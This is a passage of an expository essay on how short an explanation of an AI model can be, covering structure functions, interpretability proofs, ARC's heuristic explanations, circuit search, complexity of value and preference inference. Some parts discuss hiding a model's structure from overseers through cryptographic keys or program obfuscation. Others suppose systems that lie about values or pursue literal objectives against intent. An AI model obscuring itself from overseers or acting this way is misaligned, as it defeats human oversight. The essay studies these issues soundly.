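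In 1973 Kolmogorov proposed plotting the smallest possible second part against the length allowed for the first, a curve called the *Kolmogorov structure function*. For the filter, the curve starts at 1,048,576 bits, when the first part has no room for any rule, and falls by 131,072 bits once the first part has the 100 bits it needs to state the rule. After that, each bit added to the first part saves only one bit in the second, because the first part has already captured all the structure. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* proves that, at each permitted length, the model with the shortest two-part code is always among the best-fitting models.

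Ordinary compression methods can approximate such curves. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe an experiment on a picture of a cross with random noise added. An exact copy of the noisy picture took about 3,100 bits. The best approximation at about 250 bits differed from the clean cross in only three places, and longer approximations began to reproduce the noise. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, also report good results for several kinds of objects, though their search is slow.

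Noise in this sense can matter to an overseer. If a filter allows a few arbitrary requests that it should refuse, a two-part code may well put those exceptions in the second part, and an explanation that keeps only the first part will omit them.

Epstein (2024) raises a more basic objection in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*. He proves that the structure function is flat for every string that contains little information about which programs halt, and argues that all strings in the physical world are of this kind. If so, the theory would find almost no structure in them beyond a very short first part. He concludes that two-part codes are useful only if we restrict the kinds of model allowed in the first part.

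### Structure that an observer can find

One natural restriction is on computing time. With unlimited time, a few physical laws and a suitable starting state might be enough to reproduce the swirls of two mixing fluids. A person with limited time would learn more from a description of the swirls. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called *epiplexity* for observers with limited computing time. They choose the program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit and that minimises the sum of its own length and the expected number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The program's length is the epiplexity, and the expected number of bits is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random.

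Suppose a cryptographic generator filled in the filter's table from a secret 256-bit key. The key and the generator together are an exact explanation of the filter, and they are far shorter than the table. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find that explanation in a practical amount of time. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output of such generators has almost the maximum possible entropy and almost no epiplexity. So although this filter is simple by Rao's measure, an overseer without the key can't explain it any better than a filter whose table was filled in by coin tosses.

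They also experimented with cellular automata, rows of cells that turn on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to name one. The researchers ran three of the rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as they used more computation, which indicates a large amount of structure that an observer can learn. The three programs are almost the same length, so program length doesn't predict these differences.

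The simplest way to estimate epiplexity is to plot a network's prediction error during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. This heuristic typically gives a figure several times larger than a more rigorous but slower method does. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to help developers choose training data, so it does not measure how much people can understand. But if a network has learned a lot of structure, a replacement that keeps all of it is unlikely to be short. Only experiments on trained networks can show how much a shorter replacement would lose.

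### True statements about a model

A true statement about part of a model's behaviour is also an explanation in the ordinary sense, and it may be enough for an overseer. An example is "This filter refuses every request that begins 111". It doesn't cover the other 917,504 requests, so it can't be wrong about them. For the filter that is random on those requests, the statement takes about 100 bits, whereas a replacement with an error of 1 per cent takes about 835,000.

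The difference arises because a replacement has to give an answer for every input, including those it has no information about. If we turn the statement into a replacement by adding "and allows everything else", it will be wrong about half of the free requests, or roughly 44 per cent of all requests. The part about 111 is as accurate as before.

Rao comes close to this reply by recommending that regulators set separate requirements for separate purposes, with each explanation accurate only on the inputs that matter for its purpose. If the purpose is to check the forbidden requests, the answer "refuse" is an exact explanation for all 131,072 of them. Article 13 can also be satisfied with statements about the system. Much of it lists what the instructions for use must contain, such as the system's level of accuracy and foreseeable risks, and nothing in it requires a simple function that reproduces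 the system's answers.

A statement about a model can be short even when the model has no structure. A filter made from coin tosses almost certainly refuses between 49 and 51 per cent of requests, and an overseer can say so in one line. But a short statement can't settle many unrelated details. Specifying how this filter answers a thousand particular requests takes about a thousand bits. A statement must also be true, and even a short one can take many tests to check, such as the 131,072 black-box tests for the 111 rule.

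A statement also answers only the question that somebody thought to ask. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for may prefer a replacement, because they can try it on any input. But a replacement for the request filter that has an error of 1 per cent can be wrong about as many as 10,485 requests. If the filter has fewer dangerous exceptions than that, the replacement could miss all of them.

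## How far trained networks have been explained in practice

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find short, accurate explanations of real networks by working backwards from the weights to an algorithm that people can follow. Their most exact results are for networks far smaller than any commercial model.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the average network gets 99.92 per cent of them right. Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how the network works, but it takes a lot of computation. The researchers wanted to know how much shorter the proof could be if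 it used such understanding.

The networks use a simple method. A transformer's *attention* mechanism sets the weight of each item in the input, and here it gives each number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1. The network then copies the number with the most weight.

One of the shorter proofs uses the fact that if a transformer of this kind is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. To cover 50, 20, 30, 9, for example, the proof checks inputs such as 50, 20, 20, 9 and 50, 30, 30, 9. Still shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time, or replace part of the network with a simpler approximation. They assume the worst about whatever they leave out, so the accuracy they certify is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy.

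The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with approximate figures for the second and fourth columns.

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 per cent | 1.1 billion |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3 per cent | 16,000 |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2 per cent | 8,000 |
| Two at a time, simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5 per cent | 4,000 |

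The *unexplained dimensionality* is the number of values that would still be needed to describe the network's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions about its structure were right. The exhaustive proof assumes nothing, so it needs all 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The other proofs need far fewer values, but the network has only about 8,300 weights. Even the last proof in the table needs about half as many values as there are weights, so these explanations are far shorter than a full list of the network's outputs but not much shorter than a list of its weights.

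The average network gets about 13,000 inputs wrong, whereas the second proof in the table leaves nearly 790,000 uncertified. An overseer who only wanted to know average accuracy would do better with a few hundred random tests. Compact proofs are more useful for measuring understanding, because among proofs of the same length, certified accuracy tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

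The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the accumulation of small errors. A hundred errors of plus or minus one, with random signs, typically add up to about ten, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a hundred. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof certified almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

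### Proofs as a test of rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks that combine permutations. Each network takes two rearrangements of five objects as input and outputs the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 inputs are possible. Two earlier groups had published different explanations of how such networks work.

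The team trained 100 networks and turned one of the earlier explanations into a proof, but it certified an accuracy of only 0 per cent for every network. Their own explanation, which combines observations from both groups, certified an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks. Checking it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input.

The new explanation also certified nothing for roughly half the networks. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45 departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as lacking some of the neurons it requires, so the failed proofs had revealed gaps in the researchers' understanding. The average certified accuracy for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent.

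Researchers more commonly test an explanation by altering parts of the network and checking whether its outputs change as expected. This test was less informative here because it gave similar results even on a network for which the older explanation could not be right. A failed proof is also inconclusive, because an explanation can be partly correct but too incomplete to certify anything.

An explanation can also be accurate without compressing anything. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes this criticism of an earlier analysis of networks that add numbers as on a clock face. The earlier analysis described part of the network by going through every input, which amounts to listing that part's inputs and outputs in a table.

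### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to allow for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, and that proving the absence of a hidden pattern is hard. For example, mathematicians expect that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody has proved it. ARC therefore works on *heuristic explanations*, which assume that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. Such an explanation gives a best guess, which people can revise if they find more structure.

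ARC measures the quality of an explanation in bits of surprise. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total surprise is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning everything in it that worked out by chance, plus the surprise that remains given the explanation. This sum resembles the two-part code, but it measures how well someone has explained one particular fact about a system.

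ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that reads eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output looks like a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An explanation that the last gate is an OR takes one bit to state. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. Adding the one bit for the explanation gives a total of about 107 bits.

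The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE, which makes their OR always TRUE. Checking that the halves are opposites takes another 22 yes-or-no observations about the gates, for a total of 23 bits.

The circuit's designer had chosen the top half at random, which took 21 binary choices, and then built the bottom half to be its opposite. The explanation works whatever those choices were. It completely explains why the output is always TRUE, but doesn't describe what either half computes.

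Researchers can also use surprise accounting to decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. If only one random network in 2^40 would do a task as well as a trained one, training has supplied 40 bits of *optimisation*. An explanation with a total surprise of 40 bits accounts for everything that training achieved, so there is no reason to expect a better one.

### Tiny networks that are still hard to explain

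ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, each with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99 per cent | 100 per cent | Yes |
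| 32 | 3 | 98.5 per cent | 99.99 per cent | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 per cent | 99 per cent | No |

ARC uses two standards for explanations of trained networks. Full understanding requires the total surprise to be no greater than the amount of optimisation. The more practical standard is to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, without relying on sample inputs, at least as precisely as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

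The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC's hand-built network finds it with two neurons and weights of 1 and −1. After the network reads x and then y, the first neuron holds y − x if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the second neuron does the same for x − y. The network chooses the first position when the first neuron holds the larger value. For the list 3, 5, the first neuron holds 2 and the second holds 0, so the network correctly picks the 3.

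The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. Its choice depends on the sign of ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are on. This divides the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, x and y can't be equal, so checking which of a and b is larger is enough. In the other two, x and y can be almost equal, so a and b must be almost equal too. They agree to within about one part in 2,048. ARC uses this to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

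These checks amount to 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the first four regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. The weights take 320 bits, at 32 bits each. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, so it considers this network fully understood.

Checking every region soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC reduced the work for the 32-weight network by using approximate symmetries. In the 432-weight network, researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One neuron approximately holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative. A hand-built network with 22 similar neurons is more accurate than the trained one, but most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in it. The researchers therefore know a good way to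 do the task, but they can't explain the trained network's accuracy from its weights.

Some readers of the forum LessWrong took up the challenge. Martin Keane found that the network's internal state follows a spiral over time, and that its angle along the spiral indicates a position in the list. A smaller correction indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. When he set every number except the top two to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, which suggests that the smaller numbers cause the errors. Almost any deletion inside the network did serious damage, so he could not explain the network by isolating a small part that produced its behaviour. He described his account as lengthy, with "a fair amount of hand waving". Another reader found a simple formula that closely fitted four of the neurons, but also did not consider it a full explanation.

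In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about these networks at the end of August, Hilton (2026) still described matching the accuracy of random testing as surprisingly difficult. ARC has said that matching it for most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough. If researchers can't match random testing on a network with 432 weights, they are a very long way from doing so on one with ten billion.

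### Features in language models

Researchers therefore use coarser methods on language models. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite each list as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. One feature might be active in text about bridges and another inside quotation marks.

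Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to be accurate while using few active features, which favours very large dictionaries. In the extreme case, a dictionary could contain a separate feature for every example, so only one feature would be active at a time, but nobody would learn anything about the model from it.

In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed scoring features by description length, the number of bits needed to record which features are active and how strongly, for a given accuracy. Naming one of a thousand features takes 10 bits and naming one of 16 million takes 24, so a larger set of features helps only if each description can use fewer of them. When they tried this on images of handwritten digits, features for line segments scored better than features for whole memorised digits or for tiny fragments.

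But this score measures how well the features describe the activations, not how well they explain what the model does next. Researchers can test the latter by putting the rewritten activations back into the model. When OpenAI researchers did this in 2024 with 16 million features for GPT-4, the altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that a replacement model made from features chose the same next word as the original about half the time. Their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

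*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) combines such features with compact proofs. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers of a model at once. The researchers trained one on a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, and showed how to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model's performance. In principle, this removes the need to write a new proof by hand for each model, but the errors are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything about the full model. Each layer can amplify the errors from the one before. If four layers each multiplied an error by ten, a 1 per cent error would grow to 100 times the size of the original signal.

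The researchers also measured *fidelity*, which is 1 if a reconstruction does no damage and 0 if it is as bad as deleting that part of the layer. Average fidelity fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. They then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron for each piece of input. In the second layer, this preserved 10 per cent of the reconstruction's fidelity, or 63 per cent if they had trained the crosscoder to concentrate its reconstruction in single features. Strengthening this training pressure made the full reconstruction worse and eventually halved its fidelity in that layer.

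### Training networks to have short explanations

Developers could instead train models to be easier to explain. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that can do a task without the rest.

One task was to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one sparse model, two neurons detect the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double. Attention then copies that information to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. Across the tasks studied, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

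The sparse models needed a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A circuit for closing quotation marks explains only that task, so an overseer who cares about a different behaviour needs a different circuit.

### Finding the smallest circuit

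A network may contain a small circuit for some behaviour without anyone being able to find it. A network with 1,000 components has more than 10^23 possible circuits of ten components, too many to try. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that, for simple layered networks, many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's answer to a single input. In many cases, even finding an approximately smallest circuit is intractable.

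Easier searches can still be useful. Researchers can remove components in a fixed order until the behaviour breaks, and the circuit just before that point contains at least one component it can't do without. By repeatedly halving the search range, they can find a breaking point in about 20 tests, even with a million components. But the circuit may be far from the smallest.

A circuit from which nothing more can be removed is not necessarily the smallest. Suppose component A can produce a behaviour alone, and B and C can produce it together. A search that removes A first will end with B and C, because both are then needed, and will miss the smaller circuit containing only A.

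*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full model over a continuous range of inputs, and offers several guarantees of minimality. Its experiments cover vision models. The circuit researchers find can also depend on which examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this problem with a method whose results are provably stable when somebody adds, removes or swaps a limited number of examples, such as five. The resulting circuits are also smaller. Both methods can show that a circuit is trustworthy, but neither ensures that a model has a circuit small enough for people to understand.

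### When no short explanation turns up

A short explanation of a network may exist even if a search fails to find one. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a program that turns small trained networks into Python code. It succeeded on 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. Short programs can presumably solve the other 30 tasks too, so either the method missed the algorithms in those networks or the networks had learned something messier.

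Researchers can sometimes argue that further searching for an explanation of a network is unlikely to help. Stephen Casper trained a small transformer on labels generated by a secret function and challenged people to recover the function from the network. According to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did not find pseudocode for the function but made a strong case that finding it was intractable. Casper accepted this as a solution, with a qualification. Recovering the function from the weights was impractical even though a definite function had generated the labels.

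Somebody could also hide a short explanation on purpose. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no practical observer learns more from reading it than from watching its inputs and outputs. If a developer scrambled a network this way, an overseer could not recover a simple original from the weights. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by monitoring training and recording structure as it forms. One of its researchers admits that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying such structure and using it to predict a network's behaviour.

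*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests that if an overseer cares about only one property, heuristic arguments might work even when that property has no compact explanation that people can understand. The best evidence so far comes from untrained networks. A network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons can have 327,680 weights, and randomly chosen weights almost certainly have no description much shorter than the weights themselves.

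ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a wide MLP with random weights without running it. The method tracks the approximate distribution of activations from one layer to the next. In some cases it matches the accuracy of random sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It can also estimate the probability of some events that are about 100 times too rare for sampling to detect, sometimes to within 30 per cent. The calculation relies on the weights being random, and ARC is still trying to extend it to trained networks, where patterns the method ignores can become important.

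## How much information an objective needs, and who has to write it down

ARC's methods estimate a quantity that somebody has already defined, such as a network's average output. Nobody has a comparable definition of acting well, and several authors argue that people could never write a complete one. Unlike the request filter's one-line rule, a rule for acting well might need far more information than any programmer could supply.

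### Complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the term *complexity of value* for the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. Arbital's *Complexity of value* considers an AI system whose whole objective is written down by programmers in advance, and which can't learn anything more from people. It argues that the objective would have to contain a great deal of information, and that a system with a short objective would do things nobody wanted.

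The page starts with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. These don't seem to reduce to one another. A weak system that maximises happiness might give people more freedom because freedom makes them a little happier, but a powerful one would score higher by creating a huge number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness.

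Defining even one item on the list is hard. In another example, a programmer tries to explain worthwhile happiness, and the AI system suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the programmer rules this out, the system suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. Each correction adds information that the earlier ones didn't contain.

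Yudkowsky was answering people who thought developers could make a powerful system benevolent by giving it a simple goal. He contrasts values with factual reasoning, which has a simple core of preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. A system that learns to answer many factual questions may pick up this core and use it to answer very different ones. If values have no such core, a system that does well on varied moral problems may still fail on a new one.

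He expects that no elegant principle will compress human values because most strings are incompressible. But as with trained networks, that is weak evidence about a particular object that nobody picked at random. Arbital's page accepts that a very small program might find human values by re-running evolutionary histories until one produced a species like ours. It excludes such programs because they would need an unrealistic amount of computation and would create and discard billions of thinking beings. The claim is therefore about descriptions that developers could find and use, whereas Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.

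Yudkowsky also argues that a nearly complete description could be worthless. A system with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce no worthwhile happiness at all, for example if the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

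The damage a small error does depends on the form of the description. Flipping one bit in the request filter's table changes the answer to one request. If the filter instead uses the rule "refuse everything that begins 111", flipping the third bit makes it refuse requests that begin 110 and allow all 131,072 forbidden ones. Each bit tends to matter more in a shorter description. A trained network stores what it has learned less compactly, so it may tolerate small errors better, but it can still lack a whole requirement that its training examples never tested.

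A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that the degree of complexity matters much for policy, arguing that even if people wanted nothing but diamonds, they wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact specification. The reply is that complexity still matters for modest requests, such as telling a system to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars.

### The entropy of harm

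Young (2025) argues in the preprint *What is Harm?* that it is impossible to write a specification that rules out harm, even if it doesn't have to give a full account of human values. The argument uses *entropy*, which measures in bits how uncertain something is, and *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a randomly chosen 20-bit request, whether it begins with 111 has an entropy of about 0.54 bits, which is less than one bit because the answer is usually no.

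Young writes O for the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I for the information in a specification. The paper's one theorem is that I(O;I) < H(O) whenever O is external to the specification, which means that knowing the specification always leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful.

The proof sketch assumes its conclusion in the first of its two steps. The first step is that O contains information the specification lacks, because O is external. The second is that a complete specification would determine O entirely, which contradicts the first. But a specification can include everything in an external O. Suppose a committee decides to forbid every request that begins with 111, and an engineer copies this decision into the specification. The decision is external to the specification, yet the specification settles every case, so the two quantities are equal.

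Young suggests measuring H(O) by how much people disagree about harm, and gives an example of 1,000 medical cases with an entropy of 0.8 bits. That is the entropy when, in every case, about a quarter of the people give one answer and the rest give the other. No specification can predict what a randomly chosen person will say in such a case, so there is a gap. But the gap measures disagreement between people, and it disappears once they adopt a rule for settling their disagreements, such as a majority vote.

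The paper also proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, where a higher ratio means a better-aligned system. The table applies it to four request filters.

| Filter | Ratio | Forbidden requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses what begins 111 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Refuses what begins 11 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Allows only what begins 111 | 1.00 | 131,072 |

The last filter gets every request wrong but has a perfect score, because reversing its answers gives the right ones. The second and third never allow a forbidden request but score much lower. An overseer can make a specification safe by forbidding too much, just as a verifier can be sound without being complete.

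Young also makes three conjectures about concepts with positive *semantic entropy*, those that people interpret in more than one way. The conjectures are that no formal system can guarantee alignment with such a concept, that an agent can't fully trust its own criteria if they use one, and that no finite learning process can capture one completely. In arguing for the first, Young repeats the theorem's mistake by inferring from positive entropy that a specification must leave a gap. If "harm" could equally well mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, its semantic entropy is 1.58 bits. Two bits are enough to specify the intended meaning, although getting people to agree on one is harder.

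The informal examples are more persuasive than the theorem. Developers may discover a harm, such as a biased algorithm, only years after releasing a system, and people may later count something as harm that they hadn't considered before. A specification written today can't list such cases. Young concludes that developers should build systems that operate safely despite incomplete specifications, which is sensible advice whether or not the theorem holds. Young (2025) repeats the claim about harm in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* and proposes physical limits that constrain systems regardless of their software.

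### Inferring goals from behaviour

Developers wouldn't have to write down people's values if a system could infer them from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't reveal those values, even if the system favours simple explanations.

They split a person into a *reward function*, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Suppose Sam buys a lottery ticket every week. He may want money and overestimate his chances of winning, or he may simply want tickets. He may want nothing and buy them out of habit. He may hate having tickets and always do the opposite of what would serve his goals.

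Watching Sam for longer won't settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if the observer already knows what he would do in every situation, every reward function is compatible with his behaviour, given a suitable planner. They also use an earlier result about *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable outcome. Whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible for some reward function. The assistant can't rule that reward function out without knowing something about Sam's planner.

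Choosing the simplest explanation of Sam's behaviour does not settle what he wants, because very different explanations can be about equally short. Suppose the shortest program that produces his behaviour has a million bits. Every explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter. Adding a short instruction to the program gives an explanation in which Sam is always rational and whatever he does is exactly what he wants. This explanation is close to the shortest possible, although it attributes no mistakes to him. The explanation that he wants nothing and acts from habit is about as short.

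Reversing both parts of the true explanation also hardly changes its length. If Sam wants money and pursues it imperfectly, then in the reversed version he wants to lose money and imperfectly pursues the opposite of what he wants. An assistant that adopted this version would try to make him poor. Under a strict Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so even a 20-bit difference would favour one version by a million to one. But which version is shorter may just depend on the programming language used to write them, so being shorter is no reason to trust a version.

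Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable explanation is more complex than the simplest ones. They argue that it has to specify the size of each bias and account for details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to include judgements about rationality that vary between cultures, and even for one person over time. They don't prove this, partly because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

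The information an observer lacks can be as short as one bit, which is enough to choose between the true explanation and its reversal, but no amount of observation will supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary additions *normative assumptions* and think that people must share some, because people often agree about each other's mistakes. One such assumption might be that people who say they regret a purchase usually mean it. The test of a household robot's values by Brown and colleagues relied on a much stronger assumption, that the robot was rational.

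### Reaching agreement on many objectives

If people have to supply some of the information, it would help to know how much communication that takes. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, AAAI 2026) gives lower bounds on this. It follows a 2025 preprint, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*.

In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have to agree on M tasks. Each task has D possible situations and an objective that gives every situation a score between 0 and 1. One objective might score how harmless an answer is, and another how honest it is. Each agent starts with its own beliefs about how likely each situation is, and has some private information about the actual one. The agents send each other messages and update their beliefs. They have agreed on a task when any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability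 greater than 1 − δ.

Nayebi proves that in the worst case N agents with M objectives and a tolerance of ε must exchange on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, however rational they are and however much computing power they have. Ignoring constant factors, 100 agents with 50 objectives and a tolerance of 0.001 need about five million bits, which is less than a megabyte.

Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable depends on M being enormous. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible situations, and the communication would be impractical if each needed its own objective. But such a set of objectives would resemble a request filter made from coin tosses, where no answer can be predicted from the others. Frankena's list has only a few dozen items, though some may need many objectives to capture.

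A stronger bound, on the order of M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), applies to conversations in which each message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor per bit and the agents must first construct a shared set of initial beliefs in a particular way. The term ν is at most 1 and measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. With two agents, two objectives, the 1,048,576 situations of the request filter and ν = 1, the bound is about eight million bits. For a language model with 10^10,000 possible inputs, it would be far too many bits to exchange. However, the bound doesn't cover every way of communicating, so it doesn't show that people have to discuss each input.

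Nayebi gives an upper bound on the work one protocol needs to bring two agents with limited computing power into agreement. Suppose the agents start with the same prior beliefs, have one objective, and need to agree only to within 0.5, with a failure probability of 0.5. They must also behave enough like ideal reasoners that an observer can't easily tell the difference. The bound is then around 10^(10^13.28) basic operations, a number with about 19 trillion digits. Another protocol might need far less. Since the agreement required is so loose, I think the figure reflects inefficiency in the protocol or its analysis more than the difficulty of agreeing.

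This family of protocols can require a number of samples exponential in D. The example that gives this lower bound uses two agents whose prior beliefs differ by only about e^−D, which is less than one part in 10^43 for D = 100. A difference this small hardly affects anybody's estimates unless something extraordinarily unlikely happens, but it can still matter if the unlikely event is a catastrophe or if somebody is trying to cause it.

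The model also omits an important factor, which is whether agents act on the score they agree on. Two agents can agree exactly on how harmful an action would be, and one of them can still take it. Nayebi recommends concentrating on a small set of widely accepted objectives and on the situations where safety matters most. One candidate objective is *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

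### Indicating an objective without writing it out

An overseer can often refer to information that the system already has. The *conditional* Kolmogorov complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can read y. If a filter has access to a library of a million safety policies, 20 bits are enough to specify which one it should follow, even if each policy is a thousand pages long. The policies still contain just as much information, but the overseer doesn't have to write them.

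Yudkowsky's claim leaves room for such methods, since he denies only that programmers have a simple way to write the goal directly. Arbital lists alternatives such as learning values from labelled data, asking people about ambiguities, and modelling what people want. For example, programmers can train a network on labelled pictures to pick out cats, even though they can't write a rule that does this.

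A yes-or-no label on an example supplies at most one bit, so identifying an arbitrary 1,000-byte objective takes at least 8,000 labels if the system knows nothing else about it. The labels also have to distinguish between the candidate objectives. Arbital's page warns that the examples might leave 50 of the 1,000 bytes undetermined, so up to 2^400 different objectives would fit every label. A system that already has concepts like those of the people labelling the examples may need far fewer labels, because it would treat most of these objectives as implausible.

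Natural language relies on such shared concepts. The word "harm" has four letters, and a listener who knows how people use it can apply it to a vast number of cases. An overseer could also tell a system to do what a particular person would approve of after careful thought. This instruction is short too, but the system has to work out what the person would approve of, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't do so from behaviour alone.

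### Barnett's argument about language models

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that language models already provide much of the description that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI expected to be hard to obtain. GPT-4 usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it follows the intention behind a request instead of its literal wording. Developers could therefore describe an outcome to such a model and ask whether it is good or bad. Barnett thought this would soon work about as well as asking an ordinary person.

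He distinguishes this from having a system that merely understands human values. Such a system might lie about them or say nothing, whereas developers can ask GPT-4 for its judgements and use the answers. He calls obtaining such a usable function the *value identification problem*, and quotes several MIRI statements that this would be hard. For instance, Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

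According to Barnett, MIRI's side answers that the hard part was always getting an AI system to care about human values, since a system can know what people want without acting on it. Barnett agrees that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares, but he thinks MIRI originally expected both parts to be hard. He points out that the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care", from an essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, referred to a system that pursues the objective its programmers wrote even after it understands they meant something else. On this reading, the programmers' failure to write down what they meant was a large part of the problem.

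Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI systems to understand language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 do before they could match people in general scientific ability. The timing matters because developers can use such a system to help specify the goals of later, more powerful ones.

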